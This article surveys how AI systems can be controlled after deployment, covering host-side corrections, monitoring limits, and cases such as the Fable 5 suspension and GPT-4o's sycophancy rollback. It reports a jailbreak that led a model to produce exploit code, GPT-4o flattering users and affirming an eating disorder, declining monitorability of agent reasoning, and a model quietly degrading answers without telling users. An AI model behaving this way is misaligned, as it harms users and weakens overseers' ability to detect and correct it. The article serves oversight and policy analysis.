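# Can AI risks be controlled after deployment? What can be enforced once a system is in use

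## What makes a control on an AI system enforceable after deployment?

Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether by its developer, a customer or the public. Controls after deployment are the rules, technical measures and legal powers people use to try to stop or correct harm from a system already in use. They matter because tests before release miss some problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST: most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in practice, and an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Only some controls are enforceable once a system is in use, and which ones are depends largely on who runs the system and who has access to it.

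### One wrong dose, three forms of release

Suppose a clinic gives its doctors a chatbot for questions about medicines. A doctor asks what antibiotic dose to give a small child whose kidneys have failed, and the chatbot recommends half of what the child needs, or less.

The clinic is imaginary, but chatbots do make this kind of dosing error. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three cases of patients with kidney failure to six chatbots, mostly in their free versions, between July and September 2025. The chatbots' agreement with doses drawn from the medical literature averaged 63 per cent, ranging from 28 per cent for Google's Gemini to 94 per cent for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. In one answer, Anthropic's Claude recommended 320 to 400 milligrams of meropenem a day for a ten-kilogram child, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200. The answer included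 pharmacological equations, most of them correct. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, but popular models still got doses wrong in research that the clinical AI company Doximity released in October 2026, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool at the time, which is a reason for some caution about its comparison.

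Who could correct the clinic's chatbot depends on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product.

If the model is hosted, it runs on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and the clinic reaches it over a network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that the host can then roll out a correction to every customer at once. The clinic can also stop using the chatbot the same afternoon. A pharmacist at the clinic can see that the dose is wrong, but the developer has at most the text of a conversation about a dose, and may learn of the mistake only if the clinic reports it.

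If the clinic instead runs a copy of the same model on its own servers, patient records need not leave the building. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps running until someone at the clinic installs the new one. The developer also cannot read the conversations unless the clinic sends them. The clinic has more control, but its own staff must notice the fault and then install the correction or return to an earlier version (a rollback).

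The hardest case involves an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A third party downloads it, trains it further on medical notes and publishes the result, which the clinic then installs. The fault may come from the original model, whose flaws carry over to models built on it, or from the extra training. The original developer may never have heard of the altered model. The third party can publish a better version, and a website that hosts the files can take them down, but neither step changes copies already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Responsibility is hardly clearer when nobody meant any harm, as at the clinic.

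The clinic can switch off its own chatbot however the model was released. The form of release affects whether anyone can correct the same fault at all the other clinics that run the model and have not noticed anything wrong.

### Policies, safeguards and legal duties

The developer's terms of use may already forbid doctors to rely on the chatbot for doses unless a pharmacist checks them. This is a policy, a rule that an organisation writes for itself or its users, and on its own it does not change the chatbot's answers. A technical safeguard is a measure in or around the system that prevents or limits harmful behaviour or use, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose. It works on every request that passes through it, including requests from people who never read the terms, but only against problems that its designers thought of.

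A legal duty is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce against people and organisations, but not against software. The CBS News report *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. The plaintiff had a known company to sue, though the suit came after the alleged injury. A patient harmed by the altered open-weight model could sue the clinic, but might not find anyone to sue over the model itself.

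A policy usually depends on one of the other two for enforcement. The rule about pharmacists becomes enforceable when the developer can see breaches and close the clinic's account, or when a regulator can penalise the clinic for ignoring it.

### Five conditions

A control is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and has the means to stop or correct it. A control can fail to meet this definition in several separate ways, so the working test below splits the definition into five conditions. The test does not come from any statute or standard.

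1. Detection: someone can find out that the breach or fault has occurred.
2. Identification: they can tell which system caused it and who is responsible for that system.
3. Reach: someone holds a technical or legal means that works on that system or that party.
4. Timing and cost: they can use it before most of the harm has happened, at a cost they can bear.
5. Verification: they can check that the correction worked.

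*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, holds that controlling a risk takes sufficient knowledge of it and sufficient capacity to act, including legal authority and political support as well as technical skill. The list above divides knowledge into detection, identification and verification, and capacity into reach and timing. A control can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, but strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. For example, a developer's ability to change a model in minutes does not help the patient if nobody has noticed the dose.

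Wrong doses recommended by a chatbot are hard to detect. When Hambrick and colleagues asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose it recommended was in some cases about eleven times the lowest, so checking one answer tells a doctor little about the next. Detection also requires someone who knows the right dose, and for some patients even experts often accept a range. Reviewers also miss many errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a trial using 91 prescribing errors across 16 specialties, in which the best arrangement, a pharmacist working with an AI tool, caught 61 per cent of the errors.

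Users cannot always identify the model behind a product, even a well-known one. Neither Microsoft Copilot nor OpenEvidence showed Hambrick and colleagues which version of the underlying software produced the answers. A hospital reporting a fault could have named the product and the date, but not the model.

Suppose that 1,000 clinics use the same hosted model, each asks it five dosing questions a day, and one answer in a hundred is dangerous. The model then gives 50 dangerous answers a day. The detection lag is the time between the start of harm and its discovery by someone able to act. If it lasts 30 days, the model gives 1,500 dangerous answers before anyone begins work on a correction. Even a correction that takes ten minutes to install prevents none of those. To protect an individual patient, a correction must arrive before a nurse gives the drug. Speed also has to be weighed against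 lost service, because the quickest remedy, switching the model off everywhere, removes 4,950 acceptable answers a day. Whether that is bearable depends on what the clinics can use instead.

Variation in a model's outputs makes it hard to verify a correction, just as it makes it hard to detect an error. If a model gets a particular dose wrong one time in ten and a correction changes nothing, ten independent trials still have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of all coming out right. It takes 29 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and they test only one question in one wording.

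### Common controls under the test

The table applies the test to six common controls. An account ban shuts a user out of a hosted service. A recall returns, disables or repairs a product that users already have. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Control | Hosted model | Copy on the clinic's own servers | Open-weight model altered by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Identification, reach and timing hold; detection and verification hold in part | Identification holds; the rest depend on the clinic's cooperation or a court | Identification holds in part; the rest mostly fail |
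| Filters | All five can hold, for faults the filter recognises | All five can hold, if the clinic keeps the filter running | All five can hold for a filter the clinic adds; anyone who alters the model can drop earlier ones |
| Account bans | Reach and timing hold; detection and identification hold in part, since users can return under new names | Reach fails: there is no account to close | Reach fails: there is no account to close |
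| Human review | Reach holds for the clinic's own patients; detection holds in part | Same | Same |
| Updates | All five can hold; verification takes repeated trials | Reach and timing depend on the clinic installing the update | Reach fails wherever users do not install it; the original developer's update may not fit the altered model |
| Recall | Identification, reach and timing hold: the host can disable the model for everyone | Reach holds only through the clinic, which can delete its copy | Reach and verification fail: nobody can find every copy |

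The left-hand column differs from the right mainly because the developer loses the ability to act on the system. The entries for hosted models are sometimes too favourable, because a developer that could act may not know that it should, or may not want to.

Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. The more basic difficulty for the clinic is that a filter would have to recognise a wrong dose, which was the original problem, because blocking every dose would make the chatbot useless for its purpose.

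Human review has the same entry in every column because it happens at the clinic, after the model has produced its answer. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the model was released. Its weaknesses are that people can decide only so quickly and that they tend to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. The meropenem answer shows how this could happen. Hambrick and colleagues warn that an answer that appears mechanistically rigorous may be more dangerous than no answer.

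### Collingridge's dilemma

The clinic, or its supplier, picks a form of release before anyone has seen the chatbot fail in use. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his account, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

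*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, change was hard. The main reason is what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. People also come to have an interest in its continued use. The same can happen on a small scale at the clinic if, after two years with the chatbot, it has rewritten its procedures and let its subscription to a drug reference lapse.

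*Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the conclusion readers sometimes draw from this tension, that control is impossible. It cites the history of civil aviation, where designers and operators built precaution into equipment, training and routine. It also finds that societies have often managed new technologies well when the way they cause harm was already familiar. That is encouraging for clinical uses of AI, since hospitals understood dosing errors long before chatbots. The article is less hopeful about artificial intelligence as a whole, which it places among technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that rules easily miss what they are meant to regulate. Bengio and colleagues call a present-day version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to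 serious harm.

Collingridge's dilemma also does not specify when early becomes late. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that it rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge is not very specific about either word. For AI models, the answer depends largely on how the model is released. A hosted model stays technically easy to change long after people have come to depend on it, although they may resist the change. Nobody can recall published weights, so for an open-weight model the late stage begins, in one sense, on the day of release.

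Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and can undo its effects at little expense. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding large fixed investments. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that if early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, nobody can judge how much to spend on it. This is a good objection, but it weakens as knowledge accumulates, and Croy himself thinks that knowledge comes gradually: forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the petrol car. The clinic's position is closer to that of the 1990 forecasters, because it knows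 that some doses will be wrong and can estimate the cost of a pharmacist's time and of keeping the drug reference.

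## What can a company still change in a model it runs on its own servers?

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the host controls, so the host can block users, requests or answers, remove the model's tools, restore an older version or shut the model down. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave these measures that name and listed them in a table, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but a company can use most of the same measures when its model gives wrong antibiotic doses.

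O'Brien and colleagues call the table a toolbox and expect developers to combine measures to suit the problem, so a company facing a grave danger need not try the mildest measures first. But they recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. A company with only a drastic option has more reason to delay using it. They also distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. Most of the measures that work within minutes only contain the incident.

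### From one account to the whole model

A company can suspend an account without changing the model. It adds the account or network address to a blocklist, which the server checks before passing a request to the model. The suspension takes effect with the next request. Other users keep their access, but they could still find the weakness that the banned user exploited. People who reach the model through another company's product are harder to block individually, because the developer may see only that company's account. A company can also admit only named customers, which would let it keep a hospital connected while cutting off everyone else.

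A rate limit caps the number of requests that a user or a product can send in a given time. It is a server setting that works about as fast as a suspension, and it slows any harm that depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit and then learns that people are using the extra capacity to run AI agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. Agents are systems that take a series of actions with little supervision. The company restores a limit for all but a few essential customers. However, a cap does not prevent harm that needs only one answer. For example, a clinic that asks five dosing questions a day would never reach the limit.

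A company can change its classifiers, the programs that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that the server can block the harmful ones. It can tighten an existing classifier quickly by lowering the score at which it blocks, but training a new one for a newly discovered problem can take weeks. A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and neither change removes the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

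The company can limit what a model does by disabling its tools. Many models can browse the web, run code or operate other software only because the server connects them to those functions, and the company can cut the connection in one change. The model can then describe an action but not carry it out. The company can also reduce how much text the model can consider at once, or stop customers from training their own variants. None of these changes removes what the model has learned. Removing it takes further training and then testing, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, training on people's ratings of answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying capability.

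A company can easily adjust the restrictions on a model it hosts, but it can be hard for users and other outsiders to detect or check them. When Anthropic launched new Claude models in June 2026, it weakened some answers about AI research without telling the people who asked. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers and researchers objected, and the company soon changed the restriction. Anthropic now either refuses requests about building highly capable AI or sends them to a weaker model, and it notifies the user in both cases.

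A rollback removes every change that came with the newer version, including the useful ones, so the company does not have to know which change caused the fault. It helps only if the older version lacks the fault. If that is uncertain, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer consider withdrawing earlier versions too. A rollback can take a day or so on a large service because engineers move traffic gradually to keep the service stable.

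In a full shutdown, the company stops answering requests for the model. More extreme versions involve cutting the power to the machines or destroying the files. A shutdown can take effect within hours and ends every use of the hosted model, including the ones people rely on, but it doesn't stop models from other developers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths, and they want customers in those industries to arrange a fallback beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also recommend contracts that require any partner company with the weights to carry out the developer's corrections.

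How fast a company can make these changes depends partly on who may order them. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For failures that fast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers, but they warn that a trigger set too low will cut off a working service. For slower failures, they want someone available at the time to make the decision. In one of their scenarios, the security team shuts a model down at about five in the morning without waking the chief executive, because the company's written plan allows it.

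### Uptake since 2023

Companies were already using some of these measures when the framework appeared. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI, which had blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text. They mainly added a procedure, in which a developer should decide in advance what triggers each measure, who may order it and what customers will use instead. The developer should then monitor the model, act when a trigger occurs, and review the incident before restoring service.

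Parts of that procedure now appear in company policies, although it is hard to say how much of it comes from this framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared elements. NVIDIA's policy mentions regular drills, and rolling back or discontinuing a model if significant misuse emerges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that policy a score of 75 per cent for its incident procedures. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) propose in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese developers also adopt advance commitments.

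Practice seems to lag behind the documents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks and for tools that return a system to a known safe version. Evidence on whether corrections work is even scarcer. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses in 6,893 entries from databases of AI incidents, including restrictions on the systems involved. They caution that a press report of a restriction does not show that anyone carried it out or that it reduced harm. The best evidence therefore comes from a few well-documented cases.

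### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

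The order did not require a worldwide shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could cut off any user but could not identify the ones it had to exclude, so it cut off everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls that establish the nationality of AI users.

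The dispute was about how dangerous the models were. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government's stated fear was broader. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

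Anthropic complied but objected. It called the jailbreak narrow, said nobody had shown it a harmful result, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all releases of advanced models. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. Dawn also quotes export-control specialists who doubt whether the law covers models that people use remotely, and a person close to the company who said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

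Anthropic's strongest technical argument was that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. This is relevant to the particular jailbreak, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The argument does not fully answer the government's concern about who might get access to the models, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

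On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the restrictions.

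During the suspension Anthropic had also trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that the little that does get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a good reason to suspend accounts that keep trying.

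The case is very strong evidence that a company has the technical means to withdraw a model after deployment. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic withdrew a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no customer had to install anything. The case is much weaker evidence about whether the withdrawal reduced risk. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the 19 days without Fable 5 prevented. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak before the order, so there was no baseline for measuring improvement. The order did not cover other models that could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses also lost it for two weeks or more, and any estimate of the benefit should account for that loss.

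### The rollback of GPT-4o

An outside warning prompted the correction to Fable 5. OpenAI had no such warning in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and it provided them.

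OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's testing failed to stop a sycophantic update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, tests on prepared sets of questions generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update because the other results were good. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

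The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for the next two days. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour without altering the model. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

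OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the first release, and had restored the old version for everyone after about five. More than half of that time passed before it noticed the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a three-day delay exposed many of them. This was still a fast correction by the standards of most products, but OpenAI had two advantages that a company cannot count on. It had a recent version that it trusted more, and hardly anyone had come to rely on an update that was a few days old.

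### When users depend on a model

The entrenchment that Collingridge described takes time. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. By then, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). People protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI made the model available again as an option.

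*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that week. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work, such as routines built around its style, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One student complained that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many also resented having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. OpenAI's reversal is firmer evidence. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

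On 29 January 2026 the company tried again with more preparation, giving about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that newer models had taken on the qualities users missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that could mean several hundred thousand people. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement on 13 February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equivalent. Only 2 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Wu's percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts.

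This time OpenAI did not give way, though the withdrawal was partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the company's API, which lets other software send requests to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own substitutes.

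Neither removal was an emergency measure, and a company with proof of serious danger might well have held firm in August 2025. But the case shows that a committed minority can make a company reverse a withdrawal that it was technically able to carry out. It also has an awkward connection with the April rollback, because users valued GPT-4o for its warmth, while OpenAI counted less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, as Wu notes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. In such a case, the trait that a company most needs to correct may also be what makes users resist the correction.

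Withdrawing a model also disrupts the work of people who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem to grow as more people adopted models and used them for more sensitive tasks, and they worried that a cautious company would lose customers to a less cautious one. They suggest that contracts should allow for emergency restrictions, so that developers who promised uninterrupted service are not pressured into restoring a dangerous model. Advance notice also helps when there is time to give it. GPT-4o's users had two weeks to prepare for the final retirement, while Fable 5's users had a few hours at most.

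### What a change on the server cannot undo

All these measures affect only future requests. People who asked ChatGPT about a delusion or a reckless plan during those days in April 2025 had already read the answers, and some may have acted on them before the rollback reached their accounts.

Information is just as hard to take back. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who gets the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it. Disabling the account then does not contain the incident, although new restrictions may still keep other people from getting something similar. Leaked software vulnerabilities are a little easier to contain. Anyone who learned of a vulnerability from Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June still knew it after the shutdown, but the software's maintainers could make that knowledge useless by fixing the flaw. The fix has to be made in their code and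 installed on their users' machines, neither of which Anthropic controls.

Switching off a model prevents an agent from taking further actions, but it doesn't undo payments the agent has sent, files it has deleted or messages it has published. Someone has to reverse the payments or restore the files from a backup, if there is one.

A host can still use its records to find out whom a fault affected. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although this somewhat strains its relations with customers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to warn the customers with the most at stake first. If a model had given a wrong dose, the developer would need to search the stored conversations for similar questions and telephone the clinics. Each clinic would then have to check its own files to find out which patients had received the drug.

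## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

People can start correcting a fault only after someone notices it, and with GPT-4o, noticing the fault took OpenAI longer than the rollback. Monitoring means any measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it, from automatic checks on every request to studies of what happened to users. It can shorten the delay, but on its own it only informs people. Someone at a 2025 NIST workshop asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

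### From signal to action

Hardly anyone can see everything worth watching. The table gives typical cases.

| What people watch | Who usually has the data | Example of a signal | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The host | A classifier flags a request for malicious code | Harmful requests that look like ordinary work; wrong answers that look right |
| Accounts | The host, or the company whose product people use | One account sends thousands of similar requests | One person working through several accounts or services |
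| Tool use by agents | Whoever runs the agent | An agent writes to a website that it was only meant to read | A series of steps that each look permitted |
| Performance over time | The deployer, if it checks answers | Errors become more common after an update | Errors in answers that nobody checks |
| Incidents | Developers, regulators, public databases | A hospital reports a wrong dose | Anything that nobody recognises or reports |
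| Effects on people | Researchers and public bodies | Overdoses rise at clinics that use a chatbot | Harm spread too thinly to stand out |

When monitoring flags a possible problem, someone has to review it, decide what kind of problem it is and pass it to a person with the power to act. OpenAI has automated the initial review for the coding agents it runs internally. According to AiNews, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and checks whether the agent did what the user intended and followed company rules. It assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending, and the system alerts OpenAI's safety and security teams to anything anomalous.

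This monitor has unusually good conditions because a single company runs the agents, holds the complete record and employs the people who can stop them. But it still checks actions only after they happen, so an agent could delete a database in the first minute of a three-hour session, long before anyone gets the alert.

Monitoring for drift is harder. Drift is a change in how well a system performs, which can happen when the developer updates the model or people start asking it different things. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 1 per cent of its answers when the clinic installed it, and now does so in 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, someone must check about 800 answers against the correct dose. At five questions a day, collecting that many answers would take more than five months.

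The 1,000 clinics that share the model together ask 800 questions in a morning, so the host could in principle spot the change almost at once, but it does not know the correct doses. Rao and colleagues quote research that calls verified answers for deployed systems "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The clinics' pharmacists could supply these answers, but each clinic sees too few cases to notice a trend.

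### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's report is the broadest survey so far of the obstacles to monitoring. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people from a consortium that NIST runs. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. (They also give a total attendance of over 250, although the three figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

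- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service is consistent
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: effects on society

The report collects expert views, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often any monitor catches anything. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, nine months before publication.

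A basic complaint among attendees was the lack of agreed methods for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure or what baseline to compare it with. Companies sell a growing number of monitoring tools, but one attendee asked whether anyone had assessed them. User feedback is an obvious alternative, but attendees expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy ones to respond.

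An AI product used by a clinic may run on several companies' machines, with the model on one, the clinic's records on another and a web search on a third. Each machine logs only its own part, so an investigator has to combine the logs to reconstruct an incident. With large groups of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

Companies also share little of what they know. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company tells it. Activity logs can contain personal data that the company cannot legally pass on without consent. No central body receives reports of serious flaws, and each public database of incidents has its own criteria. Attendees thought that what counts as an incident depends heavily on what the news covers.

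Better tools would help with logs and methods but do little about incentives. A company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. It then has to pay for repairs and may face lawsuits, while a competitor that looks less hard appears safer. Attendees complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one pointed out that suppliers won't build monitoring until customers are willing to pay for it.

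Monitoring can be expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and it needs experts who are hard to hire. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax". There is already some reason to doubt that they will accept it. OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026 after its own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*.

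### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10 million conversations with a model are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones (0.005 × 9,999,900), so only about one alarm in 560 is real.

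If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, or a day's work for more than 300 people. Companies therefore tend to add a second check, such as a larger model that reads the whole conversation. If this check keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 500 false ones remain. Roughly one in seven is now real, and four people can review them all in a day. But the company now misses 19 harmful conversations instead of 10, because a second check can discard true alarms but cannot recover what the first one missed.

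The company could make the first classifier more sensitive. Suppose it then catches 99 of the 100 harmful conversations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It finds nine more harmful conversations but also raises 450,000 more false alarms. After the same second check, about 89 true alarms and 5,000 false ones remain, so the reviewers have to read nearly nine times as much to find eight more cases. That may be worthwhile if each case could be an attack on a hospital, but probably not if each is a piece of spam.

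Human review takes reviewers' time, and it also intrudes on the privacy of innocent users. In the original example, about 500 of the 581 conversations that reach a human belong to people who did nothing wrong, and the classifier selected them because they touch on sensitive subjects. A security engineer testing their own company's network, or a patient asking about a lethal dose out of fear, may not want a stranger to read the conversation, and may stop asking if they know that someone might.

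A company can protect privacy by studying patterns across many conversations instead of reading individual ones, as Anthropic does with its Clio tool. This helps show what people do with a model, but Rao and colleagues note that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended, and a company needs some idea of that before it bans anyone. Deleting records early also protects users, but then nobody can investigate harm that comes to light later. Anthropic's 30-day limit for Fable 5 would be too short for any misuse that takes two months to surface.

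### What reports of misuse leave out

Developers have caught people misusing their models. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private.

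Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the most detailed case. In mid-September Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. Monitoring led to review and then to action, but too late to prevent the break-ins.

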